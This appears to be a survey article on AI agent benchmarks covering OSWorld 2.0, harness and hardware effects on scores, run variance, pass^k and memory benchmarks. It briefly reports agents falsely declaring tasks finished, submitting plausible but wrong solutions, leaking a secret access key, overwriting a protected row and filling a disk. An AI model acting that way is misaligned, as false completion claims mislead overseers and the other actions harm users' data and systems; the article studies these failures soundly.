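| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.2% | not listed | 500 | Offline tasks only, best of three runs |
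| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | 500 | Snorkel AI's run |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | 500 (default) | Meta's own run |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.7% | 27.3% | 500 | Snorkel AI's run |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | 500 | XLANG Lab's run |

Fable 5.1 has the highest scores, but it isn't clear how much of its lead comes from the changes Anthropic made to the tasks and grading. Without that modified run, the best completion rate is 32.0%. In the talk, less than a day after the model's release, Yuan gave different figures for Fable 5.1, above 60% for partial credit and above 45% for completion. Anthropic's safeguards also intervened on some tasks, which then counted as zero. The leaderboard has no result for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

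The offline results come from a smaller set of tasks that work without internet access. *RSIAgent* reports that this set contains 82 of the 108 tasks. When a setup failure left one task without a valid score, *RSIAgent* counted it as zero. Because the set is so small, this can lower a result by up to 1.2 points.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also estimates speed, using simulated response times. Astra took about 40 minutes per offline task, compared with about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and still scored higher.

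Equal step limits still don't allow equal amounts of work, because some agents can batch several actions into one step. With batching, Opus 4.8 made an average of 482 tool calls in 103 steps. Without it, the model made 190 calls in 190 steps, and its completion rate fell from 20.6% to 18.5%.

A lower step limit can make the gap between two agents much larger. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) lists partial scores of 46.7% for GPT-5.5 and 20.3% for Opus 4.7 at 150 steps, but 49.5% and 49.1% at 500 steps. GPT-5.5 batched its actions in these runs and Opus 4.7 didn't, so the gap at 150 steps partly reflects how much each agent could do in one step.

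More steps don't necessarily help an agent that is stuck. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), a report on a computer-use model, gives an average of 219 steps over all tasks but 186 over those on which the model earned any credit, so the runs that earned nothing were longer on average.

Long tasks were especially hard at launch. GPT-5.5 completed 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but none of the four models in this comparison completed any of the 17 longest tasks, which take over two and a half hours. Only 11.1% of the tasks that a skilled person can finish in under half an hour were easy for agents, meaning that five models had an average partial score above 0.7.

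### Why the agents fail

Yuan and colleagues read through the agents' runs and found that most failures happened because the agents lost track of the task as a whole. The agents could usually carry out each action, such as clicking or writing code.

Agents lost track of constraints. An agent might read that a file needs a certain name or format, work for hundreds of steps and then save it differently. Or it might forget a number from an early email before filling in the form. In about half of the runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, annotators saw a related problem, where the agent's plan or goal drifted from the instruction.

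**Agents missed information that arrived during the task.** In one task, the agent fills in a purchase order under budget rules that a manager has posted in a team chat. While the agent works, the manager allows an exception for one item, then raises the hardware budget and changes the approved vendor. Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed a late approval for a Salesforce purchase. Its entries might all have been correct under the rules it first read.

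In one task, a visa application requires proof of $18,000, but the certificate on file shows only $12,000. Weaker agents submitted the application anyway instead of asking the user. Opus 4.7 noticed the shortfall, asked the simulated user for a new certificate and checked it before continuing. Only six tasks test whether an agent asks the user when it needs to, so they give only a rough idea of how often agents do so.

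The agents skipped checks on their work. Of GPT-5.5's 108 runs, 90 were labelled as stopping too early or wrongly declaring the work finished. Only one of its runs was seriously short of steps or time, so a higher limit would hardly have helped. Every agent spent less than 7% of its activity recovering from and repairing mistakes. GPT-5.5 produced these labels, including those for its own runs, and people then checked them.

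Some failures do come from the screen itself. In a hotel booking task, an advertisement moves while the agent is thinking. The agent aims correctly at the close button in its screenshot, but the button has moved by the time it clicks. Yuan compares this to a person who closes their eyes to think and opens them to act. Better planning alone wouldn't solve this, because the agent would still be acting on an outdated screenshot.

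Dong (2026) also found in *OSWorld-Pro* that clicking mistakes remain a problem. The benchmark has more than 300 tasks and grades over 2,800 intermediate subgoals, whereas OSWorld grades only the final state. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on OSWorld-Pro and 83.4% on OSWorld. One possible reason for the gap is that an agent can sometimes reach the right final state without meeting every subgoal.

The completion score can also fail to reflect harm that an agent causes during a task. Yuan and colleagues ran separate safety checks on some tasks and found an agent that uploaded a secret access key along with a project's code. Another agent had about 398 megabytes of disk space left and filled the disk by downloading 372 megabytes of audio.

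### Mixing the screen and the command line

Some agents avoid the screen when they can in OSWorld 2.0, even though the benchmark is meant to test work on a screen. GPT-5.5 worked mainly through code, files or hidden program interfaces in 77 of its 108 runs, and mainly through the visible desktop in only five. Opus 4.7 more often combined the two approaches.

Writing code can be much faster than clicking, but it may produce the wrong kind of result. One task asks the agent to follow a video tutorial and animate a slide with the presentation program's own effects. GPT-5.5 instead generated finished image frames, so the user couldn't have edited the animation in the usual way. In the purchase-order task, the model edited the spreadsheet file directly and overwrote a protected row.

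The screen and the code can even conflict. Another task asks for two adjacent concert seats. Two free seats look adjacent on the seating chart, but the web page's code shows that they aren't. An agent that uses only the screen or only the code can't detect the conflict.

Agents' Last Exam, a 2026 benchmark of professional work, lets agents use both kinds of interface from the start. They can click, run shell commands, write code, search the web and call other programs directly. Only 34% of its public tasks name graphical software as the main tool, so an agent can do well on many of them with little skill on a desktop. OpenAI gives results on both benchmarks for three models:

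| Model | OSWorld 2.0, offline partial score | Agents' Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | 59.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.2% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.7% | 53.6% |

The three models rank in the same order on both benchmarks, which suggests that the benchmarks require some of the same abilities. Three models are too few to show how closely the results are related.

*OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) adds tools to OSWorld and tests whether agents can combine screen actions with the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for models to call functions in other software. For OSWorld 2.0, *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes an agent system with one part that operates the desktop and another that runs shell commands on the same machine. Most of the official runs give the agent only screen actions, so a higher score for the mixed system could come from its extra tools,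 a better model, or both.

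## How the harness, the hardware and chance change a score

Two teams can run the same model on the same tasks and get scores several points apart, because a score also depends on the harness, the hardware and chance. Neighboring models on a leaderboard are often two or three points apart, so any of the three can change their order.

### What a harness does for the model

Every harness runs the model's commands and returns the output. Many do a good deal more:

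- offer tools, which may be just a shell or may include separate functions for reading, searching and editing files
- compact the context when it gets too long
- split the job into parts and keep a task list
- retry after an error, ask the model to continue a response that was too long, or have it check its own result
- stop the run when the model says it has finished or when it reaches a limit on time, steps or tokens

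Developers disagree widely about how to do these things. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 coding agents and counted between 0 and 37 tools, along with seven different ways of compacting the context. (In Aider, the agent with no tools, the user decides which files the model sees.)

Some harnesses take over much of the planning. *OneDayAgent* (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes one for everyday requests such as researching a topic and preparing a slide deck. It divides the request into up to six subtasks, then checks the result against the original request and repairs what is missing. Without either stage, the model GLM-5.2 averaged 0.771 out of 1 on 104 tasks. Either stage alone raised the average to 0.804, and both together raised it to 0.821. The average run also grew from 28 to 54 minutes, and the version with neither stage still scored higher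 on 12 of the tasks.

Terminus-2 compacts the context but otherwise does much less for the model. The model has only a terminal pane, so it must edit a file as a person would, by typing a command or by opening an editor and pressing keys. Harbor's *Terminus-2* says that the program runs outside the task's container and never asks a user for input.

Claude Code and Codex CLI are coding products from Anthropic and OpenAI. Claude Code has a shell and tools for reading and editing files, and it compacts long runs. Liu and Han (2026) estimated in *What Does a Harness Buy?* that it sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every request to the model. mini-SWE-agent, a research harness with only a shell and no compaction, sends about 800.

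### The same model in two harnesses

The Terminal-Bench leaderboard for version 2.1 lists six models both in their developer's own product and in Terminus-2. These are the results as of June 2026:

| Model | Developer's product | Terminus-2 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4% ± 2.2 (Codex CLI) | 78.2% ± 2.4 | +5.2 |
| Fable 5 | 83.1% ± 2.0 (Claude Code) | 80.4% ± 2.3 | +2.7 |
| Opus 4.8 | 78.9% ± 2.5 (Claude Code) | 74.6% ± 2.4 | +4.3 |
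| Opus 4.7 | 69.7% ± 2.7 (Claude Code) | 66.1% ± 2.7 | +3.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.7% ± 2.9 (Gemini CLI) | 70.3% ± 2.9 | +0.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.3% ± 2.7 (Gemini CLI) | 74.4% ± 2.6 | −8.1 |

The margin of error for the gap between two scores is the square root of the sum of their squared margins, so it is larger than either margin alone. For GPT-5.5 it is √(2.2² + 2.4²), or about 3.3 points. The gap is 5.2 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. For Fable 5 the margin is about 3.0 points and the gap is only 2.7, so the two harnesses may be equally good for this model.

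This reading depends on the published margins being 95% intervals. If they are standard errors, the 95% intervals are about twice as wide as the published margins, and only the gap for Gemini 3 Pro is clearly larger than noise. That gap is also in the opposite direction, since the model did much better in Terminus-2 than in Google's own product.

Some older models had far larger gaps between harnesses. On Snorkel AI's archived page for Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.4 scores 77.3% in Codex CLI and 54.8% in Terminus-2, and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini scores 66.1% and 36.9%. Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of all failed trials on version 2.1 had run out of time. When they extended the time limit, the gap for GPT-5.4 closed, and the one for GPT-5.4 mini shrank from 30 points to 5. This suggests that the lower scores were mostly due to the time limit, rather than to an inability to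 do the harder tasks without a good harness.

The models could therefore do most of the same work in Terminus-2, but more slowly. The delay would matter to a user who needs an answer in ten minutes, but hardly at all to one who can leave an agent running overnight. The eight-hour limit in Terminal-Bench 4.0 should greatly reduce score gaps of this kind.

### Controlled comparisons

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source harnesses. Each model tried the same 50 command-line tasks once in each harness, with 15 minutes per task.

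| Harness | Pass rate, Qwen | Pass rate, MiniMax | Tokens per solved task, Qwen | Tokens per solved task, MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,142 | 36,950 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,201 | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,147,740 | 1,546,977 |

For each model, the pass rates were 0 to 8 points apart. The largest gap was only four tasks, with a 95% interval of 0 to 18 points. However, OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens as Goose per solved task, counting the tokens from failed trials.

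The factor of 40 is probably too high. Goose's figure for Qwen works out to about 13,500 tokens per trial, or 750 per turn. A harness normally resends its instructions and the whole history at every turn, which should take far more than 750 tokens. Goose's counter may therefore leave out most of the repeated input, while the counts for the other two harnesses include it. Vats and Golev mention differences in token accounting as one possible cause of the gap.

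The harnesses also failed in different ways. By Vats and Golev's classification, OpenHands-SDK submitted a plausible but wrong solution in 14 of its 100 trials, and the other two harnesses never did. A user of OpenHands-SDK would need to check its finished work more carefully, although its pass rate was at least as high as the others'.

Running each combination of model and harness only once doesn't show how much of a score gap is due to chance. Liu and Han therefore also reran the same model in the same harness. They tested seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on SWE-bench Verified, without internet access. On the 45 hardest tasks, a rerun typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks between pass and fail. Switching to another harness also changed 13%, while switching to another model changed 26%.

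No harness was best for every model. On the 45 hard tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 did no better in Claude Code, Anthropic's own product, than in other harnesses. It passed 36, 37 and 36 tasks in three runs of Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. Liu and Han also tried Opus 5 in Claude Code without the file-editing tools, then without the shell, and then in a year-old release. Each time, its score stayed within one task of its usual result.

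One exception was the model Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses on a larger set of 445 tasks. OpenCode cuts off any single response at about 32,000 tokens and doesn't prompt the model to continue. This ended 34 trials, and 33 of them failed. Claude Code also cut off responses in 52 trials, but it nearly always prompted the model to continue. Raising OpenCode's limit recovered some of the lost tasks, but too few to rule out chance. Another exception was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks.

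A poor match between model and harness can lower a score far more than that. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), the coding model Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% over ten runs in a minimal harness called nano-agent, but only 34.9% in one called R2E-Gym. The harness therefore seems to matter little for a strong model in a mature product with enough time, but this may not hold for an untested pairing.

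### Cost and token budgets

Harnesses with similar pass rates may still differ in how much they cost to run. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Liu and Han paid 4.28 yuan per solved task in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, with no detectable difference in the pass rate. With Opus 5.5, the most expensive harness cost only 8% more per trial than the cheapest.

The cost of a run depends on how much fixed text the harness sends with each request, how much history it keeps and how many steps the model takes. Because each request includes the earlier history, the total tokens sent grow faster than the number of steps. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, the hundredth request contains 100,000 tokens, and a run of 100 steps sends about 5 million in total. A run of 141 steps sends about 10 million, so taking 41% more steps doubles the total.

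DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps on average in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code. As a result, it used the most tokens in mini-SWE-agent, even though that harness has the shortest instructions. The cost per trial was nearly the same, however, because model providers charge much less for input they have recently processed.

A token limit can create a gap between harnesses that otherwise tie. In one set of runs with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, three harnesses each passed about 83% of tasks. Liu and Han then regraded those runs, counting every trial that wrote more than about 7,900 tokens as a failure. Claude Code's score fell to 53.5%, OpenCode's to 49.2% and mini-SWE-agent's to 33.7%. Mini-SWE-agent's score fell the most because it needed more tokens to do the same work.

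Any benchmark with a tight budget measures efficiency as well as ability. Its score is useful to someone who pays for each token, but misleading for a safety researcher who wants to know whether a model could do something dangerous, since an attacker might pay for a longer run.

### Is a bare harness fairer?

In evaluation, elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, for instance with better prompts, tools or limits. Benchmark designers have to decide how much of this to do, and people disagree about whether to use a bare harness or a finished product.

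Terminal-Bench's *Terminus* (2025) argues for the bare harness. At the time, agent products often stopped to ask a user for approval, and Claude Code worked only with Anthropic's models. A company may also design its product around its own model's strengths and weaknesses. If every model gets the same plain terminal, a difference in scores is more likely to come from the models. A harness that runs outside the container also keeps working when the task involves a broken network or faulty software.

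However, hardly anyone uses Terminus-2 for daily work. A programmer who pays for Codex CLI wants to know what GPT-5.5 can do in it, and the Terminus-2 score is 5 points too low. Underestimating a model is worse in safety testing, where it might lead a developer to release the model with too few safeguards.

A plain harness can favor some models over others. A model that has learned to use special editing tools may do worse when it has to type everything into a terminal. Liu and Han cite research in which models trained in one harness lost up to 29 points when moved to another. But a plain harness doesn't always give the lower score, as Gemini 3 Pro's results show.

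Some products also set or adjust the model's reasoning effort in ways an evaluator can't control or see, according to Epoch AI's Terminal-Bench page. Two models' scores might then differ partly because one product set a higher reasoning effort.

The best harness depends on the purpose of the test. Someone picking a coding tool should look at the model's score in that tool, and someone estimating risk should try several harnesses and take the highest score. A common harness makes sense for comparing models, but adding a second is an easy way to check whether the ranking depends on the harness. The release chart for Terminal-Bench 3.0 shows each model only in a product harness, so it ranks pairs of models and products.

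### Memory and processing power

Anthropic noticed that its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of its tasks were failing because of errors in the computer system, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* traces the mismatch to how the two systems enforced memory limits. Anthropic's system killed any container that exceeded the task's specified resources, even for a moment, while the leaderboard's system allowed brief excesses.

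Anthropic then ran the benchmark at six resource settings, from the exact specification to no limit, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%, and the score rose by 6 points.

Up to about three times the specified resources, errors fell to 2.1% but the score barely changed. The extra memory mostly kept containers from crashing during brief spikes in memory use, and most of the runs that had been crashing would have failed anyway.

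Beyond three times the specification, errors fell by only another 1.6 percentage points, while the score rose by almost 4. Fewer crashes can't account for the whole rise, because preventing a crash adds at most one success. The agents were also solving tasks in ways that weren't possible with fewer resources, such as installing large packages or running tests that need a lot of memory. More resources therefore made the test more reliable up to that point and easier beyond it.

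The task `bn-fit-modify` shows how a memory limit can favor one model over another. The agent has to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on each other. Some models start by installing the usual Python packages for data analysis. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves using what is already on the machine, which works under a tight or a generous limit. Both versions of the task have the same name on a leaderboard, although only the tight one rewards using less memory.

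The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems, each attempted ten times. Anthropic saw an effect in the same direction with its other models but hasn't rigorously tested other companies' models. It also noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, possibly because models respond more slowly when many people are using them, but it didn't measure this.

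Anthropic advises readers to doubt any lead of less than 3 points unless the setups are documented and match. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, that would include the 0.3-point gap between GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 when each runs in its own company's product.

For Terminal-Bench 2.1, the team raised resource limits that were too tight, giving the reference solution at least 1.5 times what it needed, as Buchanan and colleagues explain. A different valid approach may still need more. For Terminal-Bench 4.0, the team used Anthropic's method to set the limits, and most of the remaining errors came from models refusing a task or exceeding their output limit.

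### Variation between runs

Running the same setup again will probably give a different score. Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models in two harnesses, each at two settings, and ran all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times for every combination, for a total of 60,000 task runs. Within each combination, the highest and lowest of the ten scores were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym, for example, scored between 21.4% and 26.4%, so a developer could see a 5-point improvement between two runs without having changed anything.

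The scores varied about as much with the model's temperature set to zero as at the normal settings. Temperature controls how freely a model chooses among likely next words, and at zero the model should always choose the most likely one. In practice, small rounding differences in the hardware can still change which word that is.

A small difference between runs can grow because each word a model generates depends on the words it has already generated. In two runs on a task from Django, a Python web framework, Qwen3-32B produced the same first 93 tokens at temperature zero. The text then diverged, with a plan to "search for" a piece of code in one run and to "check" the source in the other. The first run searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole folder and solved the task.

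The remedy is to run the benchmark several times and average the scores. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the improvement one hopes to detect, both in percentage points, the number of runs needed for each agent is about:

n = 15.7 × (σ / δ)²

When an agent's score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, which is typical, detecting a real improvement of 5 points takes two runs of each agent, 2 points takes nine, and 1 point takes 36. These run counts give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. Few developers will pay for 36 full runs to confirm a 1-point improvement, so claims about very small improvements are mostly guesswork.

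Smaller benchmarks need more repetition because each task counts for more. If the tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0 were as unpredictable as those in this experiment, a single run of its 66 tasks would have a standard deviation of about 4 points. Averaging five trials per task would reduce that to below 2 points. The models that Bjarnason and colleagues tested were much weaker than today's best, which can be steadier. For example, Opus 5.5's score varied by only one task across its three runs with Claude Code.

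### Consistency and pass^k

An average score doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time or on different ones. The measure pass^k (read "pass hat k") shows this. It is the share of tasks that an agent solves in all k trials, whereas pass@k is the share that it solves in at least one of them.

Suppose one agent always solves half the tasks and solves each of the others 40% of the time. Its pass rate is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 70%. A second agent solves every task 70% of the time, so its pass rate is the same. Over five trials:

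first agent: pass^5 = 0.5 × 1⁵ + 0.5 × 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.51

second agent: pass^5 = 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17

| | Pass rate | pass^5 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 70% | 51% | 96% |
| Second agent | 70% | 17% | 99.8% |

The first agent is better for someone who wants to delegate the same job every week without checking it, because after a few weeks the user would know which jobs are safe to hand over. The second agent might fail at any of them. But if a wrong result is easy to spot, as when a program fails its tests, the second agent is slightly better, because it completes almost every task within five attempts.

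In a real test, nobody knows the true chance of success on each task and has to estimate pass^k from a limited number of trials. If an agent passes *c* of *m* trials on a task, one counts how many groups of *k* trials contain only passes and divides by the number of all possible groups:

pass^k for one task = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. An agent that passes eight of ten trials of a task gets C(8, 5) / C(10, 5) = 56/252, or 22%, for pass^5. The benchmark's pass^5 is the average over all tasks. With exactly five trials per task, as on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, a task counts only if the agent passed all five.

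Real agents resemble the first example more than the second. Devstral-2 in nano-agent had a pass rate of 63.5% and a pass^5 of 49.1%. If it had been equally likely to solve every task, its pass^5 would have been about 10%, so most of its successes came from tasks that it solved nearly every time. DeepSWE-preview, a weaker model, had a pass rate of 34.4% in R2E-Gym and solved 15.5% of tasks in all five trials. It solved 52.9% at least once, so its result varied between trials on more than a third of the tasks.

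## Tests of whether agents keep and use their own notes

An agent can pass tasks in Terminal-Bench or OSWorld without keeping notes, so researchers have to test note-taking separately. They have built many memory benchmarks, but in most of them the agent answers questions about a finished history it is given. Few experiments directly test the notes an agent writes itself. In the clearest one, erasing the notes lowered the success rate by 14 points.

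### Five steps where notes can fail

Suppose an agent is setting up five servers and finds that the third accepts connections only on port 2222. To use this fact two hundred commands later, after its context has been compacted, the agent has to decide that the port is worth recording, write it down correctly, find the note, judge whether it is still true, and connect on that port. If any step fails, the verifier's result shows that the server doesn't work, but not which step failed.

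Models often make poor choices about what to record. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied 44 real coding sessions in which the harness had the model compact its context into a summary. The summaries lost 6.2% of the features users had requested, but 36.8% of the users' instructions about what to leave alone. A summary written at the harness's request isn't quite the same as a note the agent chooses to write, but both require the agent to decide what will matter later.

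Agents can also fail to write notes in the first place. In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with six special memory tools. Its 261,941 responses contained only 53 attempts to use them, and 49 of those weren't valid commands. A version that saved its notes in ordinary files with shell commands had far less trouble.

An agent with a complete record of its work may still not find what it needs. When Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find the file, no model did measurably better. GPT-5.3-Codex's average score on replicating research papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

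An agent can also rely on its memory too much. In one case from *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026), an agent gave the correct answer, 50, when it had one to eight remembered examples. With 12 or more, it copied a doubling step from them that didn't apply to the question and answered 100.

An agent may have the right information and not act on it. *Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that see a command fail and later try nearly the same command again, sometimes while the first failure is still in the context window.

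### Questions about a finished run in AMA-Bench

*AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests memory with questions about the logs of agents' runs. The logs come from six fields, including web browsing, software engineering and games, and average 57,000 tokens. Annotators wrote 12 questions for each log, 2,496 in total. A model answers them one at a time, and a second model grades the answers.

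The questions cover four abilities:

- recalling what happened and in what order
- working out what had to be true before an action could succeed
- tracking how the state of something changed
- condensing a long stretch of the log to its main points

GPT-5.2 did best, with 72.26% of its answers correct. It scored 80.5% on the questions about causes but only 60.4% on those that required condensing.

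Zhao and colleagues also tested memory systems, which store a history in a processed form and retrieve parts of it on request. Qwen3-32B scored 51.8% when it read the logs directly, but 46.1% with the best existing memory system and 21.0% with the commercial product Mem0. Their own system, which records how actions led to changes, reached 57.2%. In a further test of 1,200 questions about artificial logs of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, the accuracy of reading the full log fell sharply beyond 32,000 tokens.

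In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues measured separately how much accuracy is lost when memory systems store notes and when they retrieve them. The test used BabyAI, a simple simulated world of rooms and objects. When the model was given only the log entries it needed for each question, it answered 46% correctly. Accuracy fell to 37% when the memory system HippoRAG2 had processed those entries, and to 21% when HippoRAG2 also had to find them. With MemoryBank, accuracy fell to 27% after processing and 26% after retrieval. HippoRAG2 would therefore gain most from better search, and MemoryBank from better records. Neither improvement would fix the largest problem, which is that the model answered more than half the questions wrong even when given the original entries it needed.

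### From remembered facts to tool calls in Mem2ActBench

*Mem2ActBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent's tool calls include facts from earlier conversations. In real work, users give the agent tasks that depend on such facts rather than asking it to recall them. When a user says "book that flight", for example, the agent has to realize that the destination and date are in an earlier conversation.

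Each task in one benchmark was built from a correct tool call whose values appeared in past conversations. A model wrote a request that left those values out. Another model then tried to complete the call without seeing the history, and the task was discarded if it succeeded. This produced 400 tasks from 2,029 sessions. Human reviewers checked 200 tasks and agreed that 91.3% required memory.

The main score, F1, combines precision (the share of the agent's values that are right) with recall (the share of the required values that it got right):

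F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a call needs four values and the agent fills in three, two of them correctly, its precision is 2/3, its recall is 1/2 and its F1 is about 57%.

| What the model received | F1 |
|---|---|
| No history | 10.0 |
| Memories found by the best search method | 30.7 |
| Exactly the right memories | 53.8 |

Giving a model exactly the right memories would add 23 points but still leave it 46 points short of a perfect score. Using the facts therefore seems to be at least as hard as finding them, although Shen and colleagues conclude from the 23-point gain that finding the right memories is the main bottleneck.

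The errors correspond to several of the five steps. Most often, the search missed the relevant memory. In the stronger memory systems, a larger share of errors occurred because the model received the memory but didn't use it. Models also corrupted long values such as web addresses. When the user had never specified a value, they often invented one instead of leaving the tool's default.

The test used Qwen2.5 models from 2024, so its scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform. The benchmark also never runs the tool calls, so a model doesn't get the error message that might lead a real agent to go back and look for a missing date.

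### Cost and quality in DolphinBench

*DolphinBench* (Rathi, Yadav and Singh, 2026) reports cost and time alongside accuracy, because a memory system can improve its accuracy by rereading everything before each answer, but few users would pay for that. The benchmark uses three fictional office workers (a startup's chief executive, an infrastructure engineer and a product manager). Their generated messages to an agent span several years and total about 500,000 tokens per person. The agent works through these messages, then gets 200 tasks for each person.

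In one task, the chief executive asks for a small latte for pickup and mentions being out early. The executive doesn't mention a preferred café in the request, but had said in an old message that they still go to Blue Bottle when they're out early enough. The agent passes if it orders from Blue Bottle.

Before accepting a task, Rathi and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna attempt it four times. Luna had to succeed both times with the relevant messages and fail both times without them. This removes broken tasks and tasks that don't need memory. It also gives Luna an advantage over other models, because the set contains only tasks that Luna can do.

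These are Luna's results in a harness called Hermes:

| Memory system | Tasks completed | Total cost | Median time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built into the harness | 65.67% | $61 | 44 seconds |
| Hindsight | 69.50% | $85 | 55 seconds |
| Mem0 | 70.67% | $96 | 38 seconds |
| Honcho | 68.50% | $143 | 45 seconds |
| Supermemory | 59.17% | $346 | 53 seconds |

Supermemory cost the most and did worst. With Hindsight instead of the built-in memory, agents solved 23 more of the 600 tasks, at about $1 per additional task. With Mem0, they solved seven more than with Hindsight, at about $1.65 per additional task, though a gap of seven tasks could easily be chance. Whether the extra accuracy is worth the money depends on how serious a mistake would be, since a wrong email to an investor does more harm than a wrong coffee order.

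The benefit also depends on the model. Mem0 added 5 points for Luna but 21 for MiniMax M3, which completed only 26.5% of the tasks with the built-in memory. With Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code, Honcho scored highest, at 35.8%, and every option cost more than $1,100. Rathi and colleagues work for Mem0, so it would be good for another group to repeat the comparison.

### A supplied history is a different test

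AMA-Bench asks models questions about a finished run, which tests a different skill from keeping notes during a task. The log is already complete, and the model can tell from the question that it needs a fact, and usually which one. An agent in the middle of a task has to write its notes before it knows what it will need, and writing them takes time away from the work. A bad note can also change everything the agent does next, while a wrong answer in AMA-Bench doesn't affect the next question.

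Other benchmarks with supplied histories have the same limitation. *LongMemEval-V2* (2026) extends the histories beyond 100 million tokens, and *AgentLongBench* (2026) reports a sharp drop in accuracy as the recorded runs get longer. Both test how well a model reads a record, but an agent that keeps poor notes may have nothing useful to read. DolphinBench comes closer to real note-keeping because the agent processes the messages before it sees the tasks, though the facts come from a user rather than from the agent's own work.

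Zhao and colleagues found evidence that answering questions and completing tasks are related skills. When they put six memory systems into the same agent, the correlation between accuracy on questions and success on tasks was 0.96 in TextWorld, a text adventure environment, and 0.98 on Spider2, a set of database tasks.

The high correlation between question scores and task success supports using questions as a quick way to weed out bad memory systems, but it's weaker evidence about small differences between systems. In TextWorld, four of the six systems scored between 11.6% and 13.9% on the questions, but their task success ranged from 27.5% to 37.5%. The correlation comes mostly from the gap between those four and the two best systems. The comparison varied only the memory system, so it can't show whether a model that answers questions well would take good notes.

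### A second agent that takes the notes

In July 2026, Wu and colleagues at Meta AI tested having a second agent keep notes for the first, which works as usual. At every step, the second agent reads the last eight messages and updates a store of facts (such as file paths and task requirements) and past attempts (such as failed commands and fixes that worked). It then either adds a short reminder to the first agent's next prompt or adds nothing.

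The study ran each task with and without a helper, Claude Opus 4.6. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, 85 of the 89 tasks produced a valid pair of runs. In the other benchmark, τ²-Bench, an agent handles customer service for a simulated user under a company's rules.

| Benchmark | First agent | Alone | With helper | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (85 tasks) | Sonnet 4.5 | 37.6% | 45.9% | +8.3 |
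| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (85 tasks) | Opus 4.6 | 43.5% | 45.9% | +2.4 |
| τ²-Bench (278 tasks) | Sonnet 4.5 | 55.0% | 61.8% | +6.8 |
| τ²-Bench (278 tasks) | Opus 4.6 | 66.2% | 68.7% | +2.5 |

The gains on Terminal-Bench amount to seven tasks for Sonnet 4.5 and two for Opus 4.6. If these tasks are as unpredictable as those Bjarnason and colleagues reran, the difference between two single runs of 85 tasks has a standard deviation of about 5 points. Chance alone would then produce a gap as large as Sonnet's about one time in ten, and one as large as Opus's more than half the time. The result for Sonnet 4.5 on τ²-Bench is more convincing because that benchmark has more tasks.

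One airline conversation shows how a reminder can help. The user claimed to have Gold status, but the airline's records listed them as a regular member. Without the helper, the agent believed the user and paid compensation. With the helper, the agent got a reminder to rely on the records.

The gains could reflect a weakness of the model or just the benefit of more scaffolding. In cases like this one, the model already had the information and didn't use it, which is a weakness of the model. Sonnet 4.5 also gained more than the stronger Opus 4.6. But Sonnet's helper was a more capable model that monitored every step, and such a helper might improve the results even without notes.

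Wu and colleagues tested this on τ²-Bench by removing the helper's store of notes, so that it could comment only on recent messages. Sonnet 4.5 then completed 60.8% of the tasks, compared with 61.2% with the full helper in the same set of runs. These figures are averages over three kinds of customer service, and the effect differed among them. Without notes, the helper did better on telecom tasks, but airline results were worse than with no helper.

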